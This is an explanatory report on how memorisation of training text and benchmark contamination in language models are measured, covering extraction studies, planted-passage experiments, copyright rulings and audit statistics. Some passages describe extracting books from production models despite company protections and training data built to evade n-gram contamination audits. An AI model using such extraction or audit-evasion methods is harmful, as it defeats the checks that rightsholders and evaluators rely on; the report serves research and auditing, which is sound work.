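A language model cannot reproduce most of the text it trained on. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile, its training corpus. The true share may be several times higher, but the model still probably could not reproduce a match picked at random. But the matches people look for are rarely random. A famous novel or a popular test item may occur many times in a corpus, and repetition makes memorisation much more likely.

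### Definitions of memorisation

To test for memorisation, Carlini and colleagues give a model the beginning of a passage from its training data, generate the next 50 tokens by taking the most probable one at each step, and compare them with the original. Suppose the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", it has memorised the number in this sense.

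Xiong and colleagues describe several other definitions. The table lists the main definitions, starting with the one above, which researchers now usually call discoverable memorisation.

| Type of memorisation | What the model has to do | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverable | Continue a training passage exactly when given its beginning | The passage |
| Extractable | Produce training text exactly, from a prompt written without access to the training data | A way to check outputs against the training data |
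| Approximate | Produce a continuation that differs from the original by only a few edits | The passage and a limit on edits |
| Probabilistic | Produce the exact continuation at least once in a set number of attempts, with at least a set probability | Many attempts, or the model's token probabilities |
| Counterfactual | Do better on the passage than a model that did not train on it | A second model |

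These definitions can disagree about the same model and the same text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, compared two of them on 16,647 passages from the Pile. GPT-J could complete 5,010 of the passages from their beginnings. It produced 2,417 without being given their beginnings, and 618 of those were passages it had failed to complete in the other test. (The sample contained unusually many memorised passages, so these shares don't apply to the whole Pile.)

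Cooper and colleagues used a probabilistic definition in their study of books. Their 1% threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model can reach it over 50 tokens only by giving each correct token a probability of about 91% on average. If each probability were one half, the chance of getting all 50 right would be about one in a quadrillion. A passage exactly at the threshold would have a 90% chance of appearing at least once in 229 attempts.

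The counterfactual definition is the only one that directly separates memorisation from good guessing, but retraining a large model without one passage takes too much compute to do routinely. A more practical substitute is to compare the model with a similar one trained on other data. Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to a model trained on the Pile and to GPT-2, a model of similar size that was not. The Pile-trained model completed 40% of them and GPT-2 about 6%. Most of GPT-2's successes were number sequences, repeated tokens or common phrases, which a model can continue without having seen that particular text.

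### Repetition, model size and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues deliberately included many heavily repeated passages, so their rates are much higher than they would be for typical text. The differences between the rates are more informative. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points, and lengthening the prompt from 50 to 450 tokens raised GPT-J's share from 33% to 65%. A model that fails to complete a passage from a short prompt may therefore still have memorised it.

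More copies usually meant more memorisation, but not always. One family of models reproduced passages with 138 to 158 copies more easily than passages with 159 to 196. Many passages in the first group were mostly blank space, which is easy to predict. In an ordinary corpus, it is therefore hard to tell whether a model reproduces a passage because there are many copies of it or because it is simple.

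Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in Hubble by choosing at random how often to insert each passage into the training data. They first removed documents that already contained any of the longer passages, which made the copy counts more reliable. The passages they never inserted served as a control group.

One of their measures was loss, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to the words that occur in a text. The table shows how well loss separated planted passages from unplanted ones, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The passages came from little-read books. The model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens.

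| Copies planted | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.0 |

With one copy, the planted passage had the lower loss only about 54% of the time. Finding a single copy of a passage in a corpus of this size is therefore almost no evidence of how the finished model responds to it. More sensitive methods helped somewhat at intermediate numbers of copies. The best reached 0.62 for four copies and 0.81 for 16, but only 0.545 for one.

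A low loss does not mean that the model can recite the passage. In a model of the same size that trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to make a measurable difference in loss, but it took 16 copies to make a difference in verbatim completion. Measuring loss and asking for exact text can therefore give opposite results for the same passage without either being wrong.

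These counts should not be used as thresholds for other corpora, because memorisation also depends on model size. The 8-billion-parameter models in Hubble memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter models from the same number of copies, and the largest current models are much bigger than either. Scaling by the proportion of copies alone would equate 64 copies in 500 billion tokens with about 2,800 in 22 trillion, but it would ignore this effect.

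The timing of the copies also matters. Models memorised more when Wei and colleagues planted all the copies in the last quarter of training than when they spread them evenly. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found the same tendency in ordinary training data, where models gave slightly higher probabilities to text they had seen later. The effect was clear over many examples but too noisy to show when a model had seen a single passage. A search could at least record which stage of training used each matching file, since a match in the final stage is more likely to have left a trace in the model.

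### From a model's output to its training data

A person may also start with a model's output, find the same words on the web, and conclude that the model trained on them. This inference is strong if the match is long and the text is hard to predict.

To find a length at which accidental matches would be very unlikely, Nasr and colleagues examined news articles written after a large open corpus was compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap with the corpus longer than 25 tokens. They doubled this length to be safe and counted an output as memorised if it contained 50 consecutive tokens from their 9 TB collection of web text. They also excluded repetitive strings such as blank space and lists of numbers.

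By this measure, memorised text made up 0.79% of LLaMA 65B's output and 0.12% of Falcon 40B's. Such comparisons are risky when the training data is secret, because the collection may resemble one model's data more than another's. Such a difference is less likely to explain Falcon's low rate, since the collection included part of Falcon's training data.

The counts are lower bounds, because a model may repeat text that is missing from the collection. Nasr and colleagues checked 494 ChatGPT outputs by hand with a search engine and found 150 of them on the web, while the automatic search had found only 70. Some of the difference may arise because the hand search also accepted nearly verbatim text.

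A larger collection may not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues used the growth in matches as their collection grew to predict that doubling it would reveal about 20% more memorised text. The hand search found more than twice as much. Their prediction assumed that the added text would resemble what they already had, but a search engine covers many other kinds of pages.

A match on the live web can also mislead if the page appeared after the model's training ended, because the model cannot have learned the text from that page. The page and the model's output may both come from an older source, or someone may have posted the model's output online. The page's date is therefore worth checking.

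### Phrases that anyone might write

Shorter matches need a comparison with human writing. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave commercial and open models 3,696 ordinary writing tasks, such as a tutorial or a travel blog. They searched the output for strings of at least 50 characters that also occurred in 10 TB of web text. These strings made up 7% to 15% of the output, depending on the model.

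Fifty characters are only about eight English words, close to the seven-word n-grams in arXiv's fingerprints. Some of the strings were distinctive, such as "they had to be very careful not to let the German", which appears on only a few web pages. Others were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". The percentage includes both kinds, so it does not measure how much the models had memorised.

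People wrote fewer such strings when given the same kinds of task. For stories, explanations and film reviews, the median human text contained none. The average for film reviews was above 7%, however, because some reviewers had copied others. Aerni and colleagues checked 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap and traced 122 of them to older reviews or other websites. A baseline of human writing therefore needs to be checked for copying, and a median is safer than an average.

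They also compared news articles that models wrote about real events from before and after their training ended. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, and memorisation probably explains much of this difference. The overlap for later events roughly estimates how much comes from the standard language of news reports. It suggests that about half of the overlap for earlier events does not require memory of the event.

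Almost every output contained a 30-character match, but only about 2.5% contained one of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Code was especially common among the longest matches. Even a long match in code may not show that the model memorised the text, because programmers often write the same set-up commands in the same order.

When the training data is open, researchers can search it directly instead of using the web as a substitute. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models. It uses an extended version of the Infini-gram index to find runs of words in a model's answer that occur verbatim in the data, favouring runs that are long and contain rare words. It displays the matching documents, usually within seconds.

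A tool that matches a model's output to its training data can show that a phrase was in the data, and a reader can judge whether the phrase is distinctive. But the tool can't show that the model took the phrase from the document it displays. The same words may be in thousands of other documents, or the model may have put them together from common patterns. To test whether one document caused an output, researchers would have to remove it and retrain the model, and the model might still produce the same output because of the other copies.

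### When a search finds no match

If a model can recite a passage but a search of its training data finds nothing, the search may have used too strict a matching rule. In the retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues, deleting exact matches from ordinary data left near-copies and fragments from which the models could still learn the text.

They also showed that someone could exploit the gap. They fine-tuned models on texts constructed to share no n-gram of the chosen length with a target passage, and the models then completed the target verbatim. One method was to train on many shorter pieces of the passage. An audit that looked only for longer n-grams would have passed the data as clean.

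Liu and colleagues conclude that no single n-gram length satisfactorily defines membership in a training set. They argue that n-gram definitions also ignore what the person preparing the data knew, since nobody could cut a passage into suitable pieces without having it. This matters if a developer is trying to hide something, but it gives less reason to doubt an ordinary match between a long output and a published text, because the model must still have received the information from somewhere. The retraining experiment's test was also fairly easy, since the models had to produce only 25 tokens after seeing 25.

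Near-copies also make copy counts unreliable. According to *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, some of the memorisation that researchers attribute to exact copies may come from near-copies. The paper reports that 10% of sequences that occur 32 times in the Pile have more than 32 additional near-copies. The real share is probably higher, because the search covered only sequences that themselves had exact duplicates.

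A search can reduce this error by counting every document that shares a substantial part of the passage. Winnowing helps because a copy with one changed word still has most of the original fingerprints, whereas a count of whole-passage matches would miss it.

A model can also remember what a text says without remembering its wording. Wei and colleagues trained some models on many rewordings of the same fictional biographies instead of exact copies, and the models could still supply personal details from them. A search for one version of a biography, or a test that accepts only verbatim continuations, would give a poor idea of what such a model had learned.

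#### Passages from 81 books

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 reproduced passages from 81 copyrighted books under experimental conditions. The researchers searched two open web corpora, with more than 8 trillion tokens between them, for up to 50 of the longest reproduced passages from each book. About 61% of the passages were in neither corpus, and neither were about 90% of those longer than 150 words.

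Much of this absence came from the matching rule. When the search ignored capitals and punctuation, it found many more of the passages, and only about 13% of those longer than 150 words were still missing. Exact matches become much less likely as passages get longer. If one word in 100 differs in its punctuation, a 20-word passage has an 82% chance of matching exactly, but a 150-word passage has a 22% chance.

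Even the 13% may include passages that appear in the corpora with one word changed. Winnowing would probably find these, since with arXiv's settings it needs only 12 consecutive matching words. The companies behind the three models don't publish their training data, so a passage missing from these two corpora may still have been in the data the models used.

At least 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or LibGen, two pirated collections. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* treats this, together with the missing passages, as strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models trained on complete pirated copies. The long passages make complete books a more likely source than scattered quotations. Finding the books in pirated collections adds little evidence, because nearly any well-known recent book would be there, whether or not the developer had used it. Licensed copies would contain the same sentences.

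The models also reproduced more text from books with more ratings on Goodreads, a website for readers, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Popular books are quoted more often online and probably have more copies in every kind of collection, so this result fits either source. All three models tended to reproduce the same parts of the same books, which suggests that their training data overlapped but doesn't show where the developers got it.

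### Measuring the model itself

Testing the model directly avoids many of these problems, at least when the tester already has the text. Cooper and colleagues tested 17 models with public parameters on passages from 50 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but a few had memorised some books almost completely. The contrast between Llama 3.1 70B's results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim* fits this pattern. An average over many books could hide the few that a model has almost entirely memorised.

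Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of memorisation in commercial models, in *Extracting books from production language models*. They calculated the share of a book that a model reproduced in long, nearly verbatim blocks. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the share was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. These figures come from particular test conditions and don't rank the models by how much they had memorised, since a company's protections can keep a model from producing text it could otherwise reproduce.

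A low result can be misleading for the same reason. Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 long passages that it had already produced verbatim, and it completed only 3.5% of them. A related OpenAI model, less heavily adapted to conversation, completed 75%. ChatGPT had still memorised the passages, but the ordinary completion test failed to bring most of them out.

Two versions of Llama 3.1 405B also differ in how much text they reproduce. According to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the original version could reproduce up to 92% of the words in one book, in runs of at least five words. For the version tuned to follow instructions, the figures ranged from 10.5% to 24.5%. A tester who has access only to the tuned version and finds no match should therefore report that it did not reproduce the text under the conditions tested, rather than that the model has not memorised it.

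These percentages depend heavily on the minimum length of a match. In the larger set of tests in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, models reproduced an average of 48.5% of a book when every run of five or more words counted. But 76.6% of the words counted were in runs of only five to nine words, and 11.7% were in runs of 20 or more. Five-word runs include many ordinary phrases. The researchers found much less overlap between the outputs and unrelated books, so chance does not explain the whole result. Still, readers could easily take the 48.5% to mean that the models recited half of each book.

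Some individual results are stronger evidence of memorisation. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline*, a children's novel by Neil Gaiman, in runs of 50 words or more. A report of memorisation is much easier to judge if it gives the total share of the text that matched, the share in such long runs, and the result for a text that the model can't have seen.

Someone who has found a corpus match and has access to the model can also test whether the model completes the matched passage. If it completes a long, distinctive passage, the match identifies at least one place where it could have learned the words. If it fails, the match still shows that the passage was in the data. Further failures with longer prompts, over several attempts and with an earlier version of the model would make memorisation less likely, but could not rule it out.

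### What courts have made of reproduction

Courts have considered reproduction to decide whether a model itself contains a copy of a work and whether its outputs harm the copyright owner.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German organisation that represents songwriters sued over the lyrics of nine songs. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that both the models and their outputs contained unlawful copies. The court compared the lyrics with the outputs and reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the models to have produced them by chance. The 50-token rule rests on similar reasoning, but the court did not need to search the training data because nobody disputed that the lyrics were in it.

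In the same month, the High Court in London reached a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Justice Joanna Smith held that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store its training images. The rulings differ partly because the Munich court had evidence that the models could reproduce lyrics, and partly because the London court had to decide whether a model counts as a copy under a British law on importing and distributing infringing articles.

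*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, whose authors include a professor of copyright law, argues that the London court might have found infringement if the evidence had shown copies inside the model. It adds that a court may be unable to rule on training done in another country, but if the model contains copies, distributing it could be unlawful wherever people use it. Under that argument, a measurement of memorisation could matter more to a British claim than proof that a work was in the training data.

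In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a US court considered whether fair use covered Meta's training of Llama models on the books of 13 authors. Meta won in June 2025. According to the evidence, Llama could not reproduce more than about 50 words of any of the books, so the court did not see its outputs as a substitute for them. *Bartz v. Anthropic* also involved no claim that the models' outputs had copied the plaintiffs' books.

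The lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey, wrote *Sandman Slim*, the novel that Llama 3.1 70B had barely memorised in the tests by Cooper and colleagues. Their results are consistent with the evidence in his case, but they also show that this evidence should not be applied to every book, because the owner of the rights to *Harry Potter* could have presented very different measurements of the same model.

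All four rulings came from first-instance courts. The Munich judgment was not final when the court announced it, and the High Court later gave Getty permission to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy. Anyone who relies on these rulings should check whether a higher court has since changed them.

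## Measuring a pipeline's errors and stating what it found

Teams that search training data seldom publish error rates for the search. Neither arXiv study did, and *K2-Horizon* reports how many documents its developers removed but not what share of the real cases their scan caught. A team can estimate recall by planting passages and counting how many the search finds, and precision by reading a sample of what it flags.

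### Planting passages to measure recall

1. Write or collect passages that the corpus doesn't already contain, such as new questions in the style of the benchmark.
2. Insert each one into a copy of a raw web page, before any text extraction.
3. Run the copies through the same extraction, filtering and cleaning as the rest of the corpus.
4. Use the page identifiers to check which passages are still in the output.
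5. Run the search and count how many of the surviving passages it finds.

Step 4 matters because a quality filter may delete the whole page, in which case the model would never have read the passage. The search has missed a passage only if the text survives in readable form, even if damaged, and the search fails to find it. Olsen and colleagues simulated such damage when they tested FindMyText, whereas planting passages in raw pages tests the damage the real pipeline causes. The planted copies must stay out of the training data.

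Suppose the search finds all 300 planted passages. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 1%. With 30 planted passages and no misses, the bound would be about 10%. If the search missed six of the 300, the observed miss rate would be 2% and the upper bound about 4%.

The bound applies only to the kind of passage planted. Planting exact copies of 100-word questions doesn't measure how well the pipeline finds ten-word questions, paraphrases or formulas, so each kind needs its own batch. The passages in a batch should also differ from one another. Planting one question in 300 pages mostly tests that question, because the same words always produce the same hashes.

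Short passages can also expose faults in the program. If the query keeps every hash, winnowing with k = 7 and w = 6 should find 71% of nine-word runs, or about 213 out of 300. A count of 180 would be too low to attribute to chance. After fixing a fault, the team needs new planted passages for the final measurement, because it has adjusted the program to find the old ones.

### Reading a sample of flags

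To measure precision, someone draws flags at random and reads each one beside the document it matched. If 80 out of 100 are genuine, the precision is probably between 71% and 87%. Sorokina and colleagues confirmed 16 of the 20 pairs they checked. Even if they had chosen those pairs at random, the range would be 58% to 92%.

A simple random sample of matches can come almost entirely from one benchmark. A sample of 100 matches from K2-Horizon's data would include about 85 with MMLU or MMLU-Pro and probably none with the test of causal judgement. Sampling each benchmark's matches separately is better. The readers also need to find the text again, which is easy here because the developers recorded the file and line of every match.

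The readers should agree beforehand on what counts as a genuine match. For example, one of the HumanEval matches that Zhang and colleagues list is just the beginning of a standard definition of prime numbers, which is a false positive in a search for leaked tasks.

Precision also depends on how common contamination is. Suppose 1% of 10,000 items are contaminated, and a search with 95% recall wrongly flags 1% of clean items. It flags 95 of the 100 contaminated items and 99 of the 9,900 clean ones, so its precision is only 49%. If 5% of the items were contaminated, the same search would have a precision of 83%, so a team can't reuse a precision figure from another benchmark or corpus.

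With both error rates, the team can estimate the share of contaminated items without reading the flags. In the 1% example, the search flags 1.94% of all items. Subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate gives (1.94% − 1%)/(0.95 − 0.01) = 1%. But if the true false-positive rate were 1.5%, the estimate would be about 0.5%. To measure that rate, the team could search for questions written after the corpus was complete. Even if none of 300 such questions were flagged, the upper bound would be 1%, a rate high enough to produce all 99 false flags in the example. Reading all 194 flags would give a more reliable estimate.

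### What a partial search can miss

A random sample of documents includes at least one copy of an item with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᶜ, where s is the share of documents sampled and c is the number of copies.

| Share searched | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | Copies needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 0.16% | 1.6% | 15% | About 1,900 |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 299 |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
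| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 5 |

A 1% sample, like the one Spiesberger and colleagues took of Olmo 3's pretraining data, will usually miss an item that occurs only a few times.

The first row covers the part of DCLM that *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* sampled, where 0.64% of MMLU items had a match. If every match is real, about 0.8% of items are contaminated when each contaminated item has 1,000 copies in the full corpus, and about 40% are when each has ten. The sample can't show which case is true, so the 0.64% can't be taken as a rate for the whole corpus.

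The formula also assumes that the team samples individual documents. Sampling whole files is quicker, but copies of an item are often in the same file. If 299 copies are spread over three files, a 1% sample of files has a 3% chance of including any of them.

Some kinds of data are often missing from a search altogether:

- **Post-training data.** For the later stages of training, K2-Horizon's developers released the programs that produce the data instead of the data itself. An outsider who runs them may get different wording from the text the models read.
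- **Synthetic data.** K2-Horizon's pre-training data includes about 10 trillion tokens of it, and a word search would miss any test items reworded there.
- **Licensed data.** A contract may prevent a developer from showing the text to outsiders.
- **Data from earlier models.** A new model may start from an older one's parameters or learn from its answers. K2-Horizon's developers used Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write fine-tuning examples, and searching those examples can't show what the two models were trained on.
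- **User conversations.** Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone who runs a benchmark through a company's service sends it the questions, which the company may store and use for training.

### Testing the model when the corpus is closed

Outsiders who can't search a corpus sometimes look for signs in the model's behaviour that it was trained on a particular text. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested three such methods on 25 models, mostly with data whose role in training was known. Of the 335 results, 201 (60%) were correct.

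LLM Dataset Inference compares the model's predictions on the suspect text with its predictions on similar text that was not in its training data. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses another model to write this comparison text. CoDeC puts other examples from the same dataset before the text and measures how the model's confidence changes. These examples tend to help less if the model was trained on the dataset.

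One experiment used three sizes of OLMo 2, which had trained on the training split of GSM8K but not on its test split or on either split of MMLU or DROP. Pairing each model with each split gives 18 cases, of which only three are real exposure. The last row of the table is a comparison calculated from this set-up.

| Method | Correct results out of 18 |
|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 12 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 13 |
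| CoDeC | 9 |
| Always answering "not trained on" | 15 |

LLM Dataset Inference identified the three real cases but also flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP for every model. This is probably because a benchmark's training and test splits differ in difficulty or style, and the method misclassifies that difference as exposure. It worked well in a controlled experiment on the Pile, where seen and unseen texts were closely matched.

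Post-Hoc Dataset Inference needs more text than most benchmarks contain. With about 2,000 examples per dataset, a program could often tell the real text from the generated text without using the tested model, and only 12 of 32 results were correct. When the generator had trained on nearly all of each dataset, 23 were correct. CoDeC separated large training sources from unseen benchmarks on average, but gave nearly the same scores to the training and test splits of one dataset. CoDeC is more useful for comparing many models on the same benchmark and identifying unusual ones.

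The researchers also tested models whose training data is not public. LLM Dataset Inference flagged every model family except Gemma 3 on GSM8K's training split, and the researchers infer that Google probably didn't train Gemma 3 on that data. This is weak evidence, because the same method missed known training on a medical benchmark in all seven models tested.

A negative result may mean only that the test was too weak. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) gives a formula for the smallest contaminated share that a test is likely to detect. With m items, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, this share is about 2.486/(e√m), where e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items divided by the standard deviation of the unseen scores.

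If e is 0.5, a test on 1,000 items can detect contamination of about 16% or more, and a test on HumanEval's 164 tasks can detect about 39% or more. The signal from a single exposure may be much weaker. In Hubble, one planted copy gave an AUC of 0.54, which corresponds to an e of about 0.14 if the scores follow a bell curve. At that strength, the test would be likely to detect contamination in a 1,000-item benchmark only if more than half the items were contaminated.

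These numbers are rough. When Shihab and colleagues used the formula to choose sample sizes, it failed in all nine set-ups that had passed their validity checks, and they had to simulate the actual test instead. One of those checks is whether a program given only the text can separate items that were in the training data from items that weren't. If it can, a difference in the model's scores may come from the text rather than from training.

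Zhang and colleagues note that such tests are also not robust if a developer has tuned the model to avoid revealing its training data.

### What developers disclose

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues credited nine developers with adequate reporting, but their standard was low. A developer could meet it by making its training data open, or by giving a figure for each benchmark and describing how it had measured the overlap. Zhang and colleagues did not judge whether the method was sound. They also counted filtering before training as an implicit report of zero overlap, though the reliability of that figure depends on the filter.

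The example of GPT-4 shows why an assurance alone is not enough. OpenAI reported results on Codeforces problems and said there was no contamination. Someone later found that the model solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems it was tested on and none of the more recent ones. Ten problems are a small sample and the later ones may have been harder, but a published search method would have given readers something to check.

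Zhang and colleagues also tried to get developers to measure overlap with the same tools. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed some interest, but few others did, which the researchers blame on a lack of incentives. Even a single company may use different methods to produce the figures for two of its own models.

Some newer reports are much more detailed. *K2-Horizon*, for example, documents both its scanning method and the datasets its developers had not finished cleaning. Brief disclosures can also be useful. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* includes a test on a company's own 30-billion-parameter model and states that nobody checked the model's second-stage data for contamination beyond the usual production controls. Readers therefore know not to treat that model's benchmark scores as carefully decontaminated.

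### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This duty began on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

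The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks developers for a summary that covers every stage of training, which is more than many overlap reports cover. Developers are asked to name the large public datasets they used and the internet domains in the top 10% by amount of text scraped, though small companies can list fewer domains. For synthetic data, developers mainly have to identify the models that generated it. They need to disclose little about licensed data, and they can give the total size of their text as one of three very broad ranges.

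An outsider can use the summary to decide where to search. If it names an open dataset, a rightsholder can search that dataset for a book. A match would support claim A only for that dataset.

The summary can't show whether a particular book or test item was in the training data. It doesn't list individual works or give the proportions of the data mix, and a small website missing from the list may still have been a source. The European Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a given domain. The AI Office can fine a developer for a deficient summary, but it will not check whether the developer used particular works. The template also has no section on benchmarks, so the summary is of little help with claim B.

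### An example of a complete statement

Readers can judge a finding more easily if they know what errors were made in producing it. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes five ways in which an audit that alters benchmark questions can fail unnoticed. Its researchers introduced one of these faults while repairing another. They recommend publishing a record of errors and corrections with the results. Such a record would be just as useful for a corpus search.

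The statement below describes an invented search for a benchmark of 1,200 physics questions.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Text searched | The team searched all the web text, code and fine-tuning data listed in the model's training log, 1.8 trillion words in total. It did not search licensed textbooks, which make up about 4% of the training text. |
| Cleaning | One program cleaned the questions and the corpus. It applied NFKC, converted text to lower case, replaced punctuation with spaces and separated letters from digits. |
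| Matching | k = 7 words and t = 12 words. The team winnowed the corpus and kept every hash of the questions. |
| Decision rule | A question counts as contaminated if one document contains at least 70% of its words in shared runs of seven or more, and two readers agree that the document asks the same question. The team left out 38 questions shorter than 12 words. |
| Recall | The search found all 300 planted exact copies, so it probably misses fewer than 1% of exact copies. It found 279 of 300 copies with every tenth word changed, and 4 of 100 paraphrases. |
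| Precision | The program flagged 64 questions. The readers checked all of them and confirmed 51, or 80%. The other 13 shared a set-up with the matching document but asked something different. |
| Errors corrected | An early test missed plants in tables because the search program joined words from neighbouring cells. The team fixed the fault and measured recall again with new plants. |
| Result | 51 of 1,162 questions (4.4%) are in the text searched, 37 of them with the correct answer in the same document. |
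| Claim supported | A, for those 51 questions. The training log also shows that the model trained on the files that contain them. The team did not test the model, so it makes no claim about misleading scores (B) or memorisation (C). The other 1,111 questions are unlikely to have exact copies in the text searched, but they may occur there as paraphrases or translations, or in the licensed textbooks in any form. |
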